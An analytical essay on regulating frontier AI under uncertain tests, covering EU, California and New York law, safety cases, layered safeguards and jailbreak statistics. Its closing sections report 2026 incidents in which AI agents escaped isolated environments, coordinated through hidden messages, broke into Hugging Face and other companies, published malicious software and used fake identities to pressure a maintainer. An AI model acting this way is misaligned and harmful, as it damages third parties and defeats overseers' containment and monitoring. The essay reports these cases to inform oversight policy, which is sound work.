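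Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model as well. If a signatory looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without them. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a good rule because a developer could otherwise benefit from a shortage of evaluators, but most company policies don't include it.

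The Code also exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The argument resembles G42's, but nobody needs to have shown that the reference model lacks a dangerous ability. Any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 came out that May, and Anthropic could not say whether it had crossed a threshold. A model no more capable than Opus 4 might therefore qualify for the exemption, even though nobody ever ruled out the danger in Opus 4.

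### What the Commission can do

A signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must include the safety margins, the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim version and accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith.

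European officials therefore mostly intervene after release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Act requires more evidence as the intervention becomes more serious:

1. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.
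2. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model and its source code. It can also evaluate a model without an alert, to investigate a systemic risk or because the provider's documents do not show whether it has complied.
3. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

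Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one can be fined. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

A model can raise suspicion or serious concern even if it is probably not dangerous. In the running example, a flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, which could reasonably be a serious concern. The Commission must also substantiate the concern, so it would need to present the test and its reasons for trusting it.

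The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on mitigation. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall is subject only to the general condition that a request be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, these clauses would let the Commission request a model's withdrawal on less evidence than it needs to request mitigation measures. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A provider facing a recall would certainly argue that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence.

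The Commission can use these powers only if it has staff who can question a developer's evidence. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking developments at the frontier. A regulator without such staff may do little with an inconclusive report.

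### California makes developers keep their word

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, concerns *catastrophic risk*. It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

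This list is narrower than Europe's. It excludes a model that gradually manipulates millions of voters, as well as many smaller incidents that together kill thousands. The statute also does not say how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-a-hundred chance of mass deaths is material if severity can make up for low probability, as Judge Wright held in *Ethyl*, but not if "material" means reasonably likely.

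Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set thresholds, test whether models reach them, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

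SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not specify what to do when a test is inconclusive. A developer with a more cautious framework therefore takes on more legal risk. Suppose a test cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer releases the model without safeguards. This would break the law if the developer had promised safeguards unless it could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but not if it had promised them only after confirming that the model had.

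That gives companies a reason to promise little, and most frameworks were vague to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider something.

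The scoring is partly subjective, and it measures what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The low marks still matter in California because the state can enforce the written framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also weaken its framework without permission if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule covers changes like Anthropic's in February 2026.

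The prohibition on false statements may do more to change how companies report inconclusive tests. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that ran a small trial and announced that its model "does not help novices" would be claiming to have ruled out an effect that it had only failed to find. If its own statisticians had pointed this out, it would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable. It would face little legal risk under this provision if it instead reported the trial's size and confidence interval.

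California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model's release or recall it for being too risky.

### What became of New York's "unreasonable risk" rule

New York came close to requiring more. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer described the risk honestly. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

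An inconclusive test would not have settled such a case, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what the developer could gain or avoid. The running example shows how a court might have reasoned. A model that passed the test has an expected harm of about 23 units if its release is irreversible, and a benefit of 70, so releasing it looks reasonable. If the test flagged the model, the expected harm is almost 600 units. A developer that skipped an available test would be in a weak position, since testing first is worth about 60 units more than releasing at once. Each side would dispute the numbers, and a developer could not be sure before release that a court would accept its estimates.

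Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it, and the final text no longer contains the prohibition. The law largely follows California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and report on new models, and penalizing false statements. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state counts an inconclusive test as an incident, so these reporting deadlines do not apply to one.

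California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a similar bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both legislatures were willing to hold developers responsible for the safety of a release, but neither governor accepted the rule.

### Audits and voluntary promises

When the law mainly enforces a company's own framework, someone has to check whether the company followed it. Illinois' SB 315 uses audits for this. An outside auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it described and applied the safeguards that the results made necessary. But if the framework is vague, an audit can confirm only that the company met a vague commitment. Audits would be more useful if the law also let auditors assess whether the tests could have found the danger.

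On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The companies cannot be fined for breaking it. The accord may still help by making outside auditing normal among the largest developers, but it leaves each company to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive.

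### One model under three laws

A hypothetical large American developer plans to release a model worldwide in early 2027. In its trial, novices who used the model completed a harmless stand-in for weapons work 1.5 times as often as novices who used only the internet, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.2. The company's policy treats a doubling as too much help, so the trial doesn't establish whether the model reaches that threshold.

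In Europe, if the company has signed the Code, it cannot treat the model as safely below the threshold, because the interval already includes a doubling and the margin has to allow for better elicitation later. The company can run a larger study, which might take most of a year, or add filters and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it wanted to publish the weights, the filters would not help, and it would probably have to wait. The AI Office would receive the trial's results and could test the model itself.

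In California, the company must publish a summary of the trial and follow its own framework. If the framework requires safeguards unless the company can rule out a doubling, the company must apply them. If the framework requires them only when the trial demonstrates a doubling, the company can legally release the model without them, and can even publish the weights. Either way, it must not claim that the trial showed the model is safe. New York's final law has much the same effect.

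| Question | European Union (signatory of the Code) | California | New York (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Foreseeable large-scale harm from the most capable models, always including biological weapons | Foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same as California |
| What must the developer show? | That the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin | What its framework is, what it tested and what it found | Much the same as California |
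| What does the inconclusive trial trigger? | More safeguards, more study or no release | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Who can intervene? | The Commission, which can test the model, request safeguards or withdrawal, and impose fines | The Attorney General, through penalties | The Attorney General, through penalties, with a dedicated oversight office |

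The company might well apply its European safeguards everywhere, because maintaining two versions is extra work and an American launch with weaker filters would look bad. The Code would then protect people in California too, but only while the company found that convenient.

### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

These differences reflect a dispute about how much evidence a government needs before it makes binding rules. In his veto message, Newsom made a moderate case for requiring more. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Others would go further and limit binding rules to demonstrated harms.

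Those who would wait for stronger evidence can point to the problems with acting early in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The chairs of the Act's Code of Practice drafted the safety chapter for the 5 to 15 providers with the most advanced models, but they warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission updated the threshold, many small developers would then have duties meant for a few large ones. Ziosi and colleagues add that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so if a law prescribed today's best test, that test could soon become useless.

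Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The companies best placed to look for evidence of a risk are the ones that would face regulation if they found it. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. They compare today's calls for more evidence with those made by the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which helped delay regulation.

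The running example shows how the legal standard can reward developers for not testing. Suppose the law restricts only models that a test has flagged. A developer that tests its model has a 13.5% chance of a restriction, while one that does not test has none. If the law instead restricts every model without a clean result, testing raises the chance of an unrestricted release from zero to 86.5%. Only the second law gives a developer a commercial reason to test. It also gives the developer a reason to choose a test that is easy to pass, so such a law also needs rules about the quality of tests.

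The tobacco comparison is less convincing for some AI risks than for others. Tobacco companies hid evidence of harm, so forcing them to disclose it would have changed the debate. A developer that cannot tell whether its model helps novices make a virus may have no hidden evidence to disclose. Requiring it to publish an inconclusive trial is worthwhile, but won't settle whether the model helps them.

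A third group proposes laws that produce evidence first. After his veto, Newsom asked experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models without fear of legal retaliation, and that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a paper by Rishi Bommasani and others published in *Science* that year, made a similar case. Several of its authors had worked on the report. SB 53 adopted much of this approach.

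Despite the dispute, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also want regulation to aim first at finding and studying risks. They list 15 measures for doing so, including model registration, independent assessments and incident reports. Few people on any side object to collecting more evidence, except over the cost. The sides disagree about what developers should have to do before that evidence is available.

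Laws that only generate evidence do not specify what to do while the evidence is incomplete. In biology, it could stay incomplete for a long time, as the Boston trial and Anthropic's unresolved doubts about Opus 4 suggest. A legislature that plans to set firmer rules once the evidence is clear may find that each new model makes it uncertain again.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not be left to decide alone in the meantime, and that governments, academics and civil society should help to set and oversee the thresholds, with margins for uncertainty. Their reason is that regulators of food and medicines do not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. This comparison supports independent judgement more than any particular threshold. Unlike a drug regulator, an independent body would have to rely on the same substitute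 tests as the company, though it would have less reason to interpret the results favourably.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets and tests its thresholds, but not what it will assume when a test is inconclusive. California could deal with part of the problem, without banning any model, by requiring developers to state that assumption. Each company would still choose its own, but outsiders could compare the assumptions before a release, and the Attorney General could hold each company to the one it chose.

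## Choosing safeguards while the question is open

A developer that assumes a model is dangerous until shown otherwise still has to decide how much protection to add. The same doubt could justify anything from checking more of the model's activity to stopping work on it. These options differ in how much the developer loses if the model turns out to be harmless, and in how easily the developer can undo them.

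| Safeguard | What the developer does | Main cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Checks what users and the model do, and steps in when something looks dangerous | Computing power, staff time and some privacy | Easy to reduce |
| Refusals and filters | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and blocks some that it would answer | Legitimate users lose some answers | Filters are quick to change; refusals need retraining |
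| Restricted access | Offers the riskiest abilities only to vetted users | Everyone else goes without them | Easy to widen; hard to narrow once people have used the abilities |
| Weight security | Encrypts the weights and limits who can reach them | Engineering work and slower research | Easy to relax, but useless after a theft |
| Isolated development | Trains and tests the model on computers cut off from the internet | Rebuilding systems, and delays to research | Possible to relax in stages |
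| Delay | Postpones a release or a training run | Lost use and revenue, and ground lost to rivals | The work can resume, but the time is gone |
| Halt | Stops developing or offering the model until conditions change | All of the model's benefits | Possible to end, though harder as staff and customers leave |

The table lists the options roughly from least to most disruptive, but less disruptive options are not always cheaper. Users may hardly notice monitoring, yet OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded system added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

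To act in proportion, a developer has to match each safeguard to a step on the path to harm. Filters on a public service, for example, offer no protection if the weights are stolen. If the concern is harm through customers' use of the model, isolating the training computers adds expense without reducing that risk.

A light safeguard also helps some models more than others. OpenAI placed its models in simulated office software, gave them ambiguous instructions and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. When it told GPT-5.6 Sol which actions needed the user's approval, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Telling Astra the same thing lowered its rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. This guidance takes little effort to add, so it makes sense to keep it for both models, but a developer could not rely on it to make Astra much safer.

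Sometimes the appropriate safeguard does not exist yet. If a model needed protections that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company's 2025 policy required it to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. A short delay can do this while engineers build a less disruptive safeguard.

### When "the model is unable" no longer works

While a model fails at the elementary steps of a harmful task, its developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, and the quality of its filters hardly matters. Once evaluators can't rule out that ability, the developer can still defend a release, but only by assuming that the model could cause the harm and showing that the safeguards would prevent it.

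Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" of this kind in its recommendations for the industry. For known biological or chemical weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal its model weights. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions that users cannot reliably and sustainably bypass, and precautions against opportunistic theft.

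For novel weapons, the argument must hold against well-funded and well-staffed attackers as well. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. It expects to keep meeting the standard for known weapons, but does not guarantee this, and it states no such expectation for novel weapons.

This kind of argument has an advantage when nobody can safely test the ability itself, because testers can still try to get forbidden answers out of a model and count how often they succeed. Disagreement about whether the model would help a novice then matters less.

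The drawback is that safeguards must keep working against people trying to defeat them. Clever phrasing can't give a model a skill it lacks, but if only a filter blocks a skill the model has, one person can find a way around the filter and publish it. A developer that releases the weights cannot make this argument unless its safeguards would survive retraining.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries set out such arguments in safety cases, each tied to a particular context of use, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify developing or releasing a system.

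A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. For a hosted model that might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks, the main claim could be that offering it for the next six months will not significantly raise the chance of such an attack. That claim might rest on four others:

1. Users cannot get dangerous help from the model often enough to matter. The evidence would come from people and programs that try to break the safeguards.
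2. Nobody can steal the weights. Security audits and simulated break-ins would support this.
3. The model will not start an attack itself, or staff will stop it in time. The developer would need behaviour tests, monitoring records and drills.
4. No other route leads to the harm. Outside reviewers can look for one, but no test can show that they have thought of everything.

If the developer is 95% confident in each claim, its confidence that all four hold could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how likely the claims are to fail together. If they are independent, it is 81%, so even when every claim looks solid, there can be about a one-in-five chance that at least one is wrong.

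Developers may also learn little about new failures from evidence about past ones. Before putting a model back into internal use in July 2026, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. This is decent evidence that at least those incidents would not recur.

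In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a safety case for a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company. One claim in the safety case was that the company could take the agent out of service if this happened. They challenged this claim on timing: staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable during the period the claim covered, and its code might already be in products the company had shipped.

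Barrett and colleagues worry more that the people who approve a safety case may not understand it. Writing a good case used to show that its writers understood the system. Developers now work under time pressure and can have an AI model produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers record what they do and do not understand, and that others test whether the decision-makers can explain the case, use it to make predictions and challenge it. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so it is unclear how well they would work.

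### How much a second layer adds

Developers usually claim that several layers of protection make up for the weakness of each. OpenAI published a figure for one of Astra's layers, the model's own refusals. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, Astra refused all but about one in twelve cyber requests (91.5%), compared with 59% for Sol.

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

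1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Now suppose that a filter independently stops 95% of the requests that get past the model. The 95% is an illustrative number, not one of OpenAI's. An attempt then beats both layers with probability 0.085 × 0.05, or 0.425%, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00425)^10 ≈ 4%.

With a hundred attempts, the chance rises to 35%, so the number of attempts an attacker gets matters. If each failed attempt carried a 10% chance that the developer would close the account, an attacker's chance of ever succeeding from that account would be about 4%. Monitoring can therefore help even if it never blocks a request itself, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

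Attempts may not be independent. An attacker who repeats a prompt that Astra always refuses gains nothing, so in that case the calculation overstates the risk. But attackers can learn from each refusal. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Attackers can also share a prompt that works, and everyone who has it may then succeed on the first try.

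The refusal rate depends on who wrote the prompts. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, although half of each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Prompts written to defeat Astra might produce a lower rate.

The layers may also fail on the same requests. A request disguised as routine maintenance could get past both the model and the filter, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. If the filter stopped only half of the requests that got past the model, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be 35%, not 4%. A filter that stops 95% of all dangerous requests may stop far fewer of those that get past the model, so the developer should measure the filter on those requests.

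People can also remove several layers at once. OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the Hugging Face break-in as part of its testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident had they been on.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI used nearly every option in the table during the summer of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, the company stopped its frontier models from working in its research clusters on tasks that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

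On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. In response, it paused some internal work and added isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

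OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Astra's release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

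The most restrictive measures lasted only a short time, which OpenAI used to build less restrictive ones that it could keep in place. It also moved safety and alignment research to the secured environments first. This was sensible, because pausing all research equally would have delayed the work needed to end the pause. OpenAI still reported great cost and delays to its research.

OpenAI staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This applies the logic of precautionary classification to a single alert. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone steps in. By November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of the delay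 therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

The stronger isolation soon failed when, on 20 September, a research model in training got round the network barriers and gained limited internet access, IT之家 reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and how OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack them. The findings concerned escapes from isolated machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

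OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment once people are using it. This is reasonable only if there is strong evidence of good behaviour by then, and such evidence is harder to get because Astra is often aware that it is being tested.

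### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and a safety case for an AI model may be less rigorous than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

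OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which a run may not proceed. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

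Asking for the case before a run continues is better than asking for it before release, because by release the developer has already paid for the training and the model may already have done harm inside the company. Multiple vetoes also mean that no manager can approve a run alone. But every manager with a veto works for the developer, and the guidelines do not cover use of the model after training, inside or outside the company.

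OpenAI's guidelines mostly describe what a developer should do, while Anthropic's "strong argument" requirement describes what a developer should be able to show. An auditor could check OpenAI's practices fairly easily, but a company could follow all of them and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic's requirement is closer to what the public needs to know, but an auditor would find it harder to judge whether a developer had met it. A good rule would probably combine the two.

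Neither company has solved the problem of rivals that take fewer precautions. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later proposed common standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would prove that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

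### False alarms and lost use

Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attempts at a serious attack, and a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. It would flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 105 for every attack it caught. A filter that caught only 90 attacks but flagged 0.1% of legitimate requests would raise about 11 false alarms for every attack it caught. The second filter might protect people better, because staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real attack may stop taking them seriously.

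The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the interrupted task can continue. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the monitor flags a task that another company's software runs through the API, the task stops, which could waste hours of work.

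OpenAI expected its safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wants, but did not estimate how often they would interrupt legitimate work. It first offered advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios points out that, in the meantime, the limits would keep some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing flaws in their own systems. If OpenAI published the rate of false alarms for each group of users, outsiders could judge whether the protection was worth this disruption.

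Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. That result covers only the model's responses, not the filters and monitors around it, so it does not show that users will face fewer restrictions overall.

In the running example, an irreversible release of a dangerous model does 2,000 units of harm. Suppose each layer of safeguards prevents 80% of the harm that would otherwise remain. Suppose also that the losses from computing, false alarms and lost use total 8 units for the first layer, 12 for the second and 15 for the third.

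| What the developer knows | Chance of danger | Expected harm without safeguards | Prevented by first layer (cost 8) | By second (cost 12) | By third (cost 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test was clean | 1.2% | 23 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| No test yet | 5% | 100 | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| The test flagged the model | 30% | 593 | 474 | 95 | 19 |

Before any test, two layers of safeguards are worth the burden they impose. A clean test lowers that number to one, and a test that flags the model raises it to three. If better filters cut the burden of the second layer from 12 units to 3, it would be worth adding even after a clean test. Reducing false alarms can therefore make a model safer, because it justifies using more safeguards.

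Without safeguards, the developer would have to shelve a flagged model. With three layers, releasing it after the test is worth 70 − 35 − 5, or about 30 units. But if the second and third layers share some of the first one's blind spots and each prevents only 40% of the remaining harm, about 43 units of expected harm are left rather than 5. The release is then worth −8, and the developer should shelve the model. The developer needs to test the three layers together before relying on them, against attackers who already know how to beat the first.

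## Revising the judgement as evidence arrives

Safeguards that a developer adds while a question is open are provisional, so the developer should decide at the start what evidence would lead it to add more or remove some. Once staff have a product to ship or an earlier decision to defend, they can find reasons to discount almost any new result.

The developer should write down which findings would change its judgement, who must review them, and by when. For a model it released after a clean test, it might decide to suspend the clearance if the model breaks into any outside system. The head of safety would then have three days to restrict the model or explain why not. The clearance would expire after six months even without a break-in.

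In the running example, a model that passes the test has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If the model then causes an incident that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the chance rises to about 10%. Six months without a noticeable incident would lower the chance only from 1.2% to 0.8%, assuming a dangerous model had a 30% chance of causing one in that time and a safe model almost none. An incident should therefore prompt an immediate review, while a period without incidents can be considered at the next scheduled one.

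Lifting a precaution takes more evidence than imposing one. A model that the test flagged has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A clean result on a second test with unrelated blind spots would reduce that to about 9%, and a clean result on a third such test would reduce it to just over 2%. A developer that keeps safeguards in place unless the chance of danger is below 2% would still keep them after both clean results.

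### What each source of evidence can show

An incident report can prove that something is possible. It gives little idea of how often it happens, because people report only what they notice and rarely know how many uses passed without trouble.

Monitoring covers far more uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Such a record shows that people are attempting misuse and how they go about it, but it leaves out whatever the monitors missed and anything that happened where the developer had no monitors. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors chat with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters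 off*. The company thought this was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now considered other undiscovered gaps more likely. It corrected its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning as well as its results. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about models automating research. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated that risk "low" in August, but with less conviction than before because its best tests could no longer measure further improvement.

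Reviewers depend on what the developer lets them see. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The first signs of trouble, however, dated from May. Anthropic's later agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the dates of Anthropic's own incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

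Experts can also forecast dangers that have not appeared yet, though they make mistakes in both directions. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy network, while Hong and colleagues expected far more novices to finish their laboratory tasks than did. A wrong forecast is still useful because it can prompt a review. If models do something a year before a developer's experts expected it, every judgement that relied on those experts needs to be reviewed.

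### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that were supposed to work alone left each other messages in a shared software store, used flaws in the store to reach the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers. Of the 898 problems in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198.

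OpenAI had some evidence of this weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software store, but the leaders who handled the problem did not know about the message board. They fixed the flaws they had found and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

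OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would ever have found the incidents on its own.

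On 28 July AISI found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

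Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
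| How the incident came to light | A security alert eight days after the break-in | A search of old transcripts | A security alert three days after the behaviour began |
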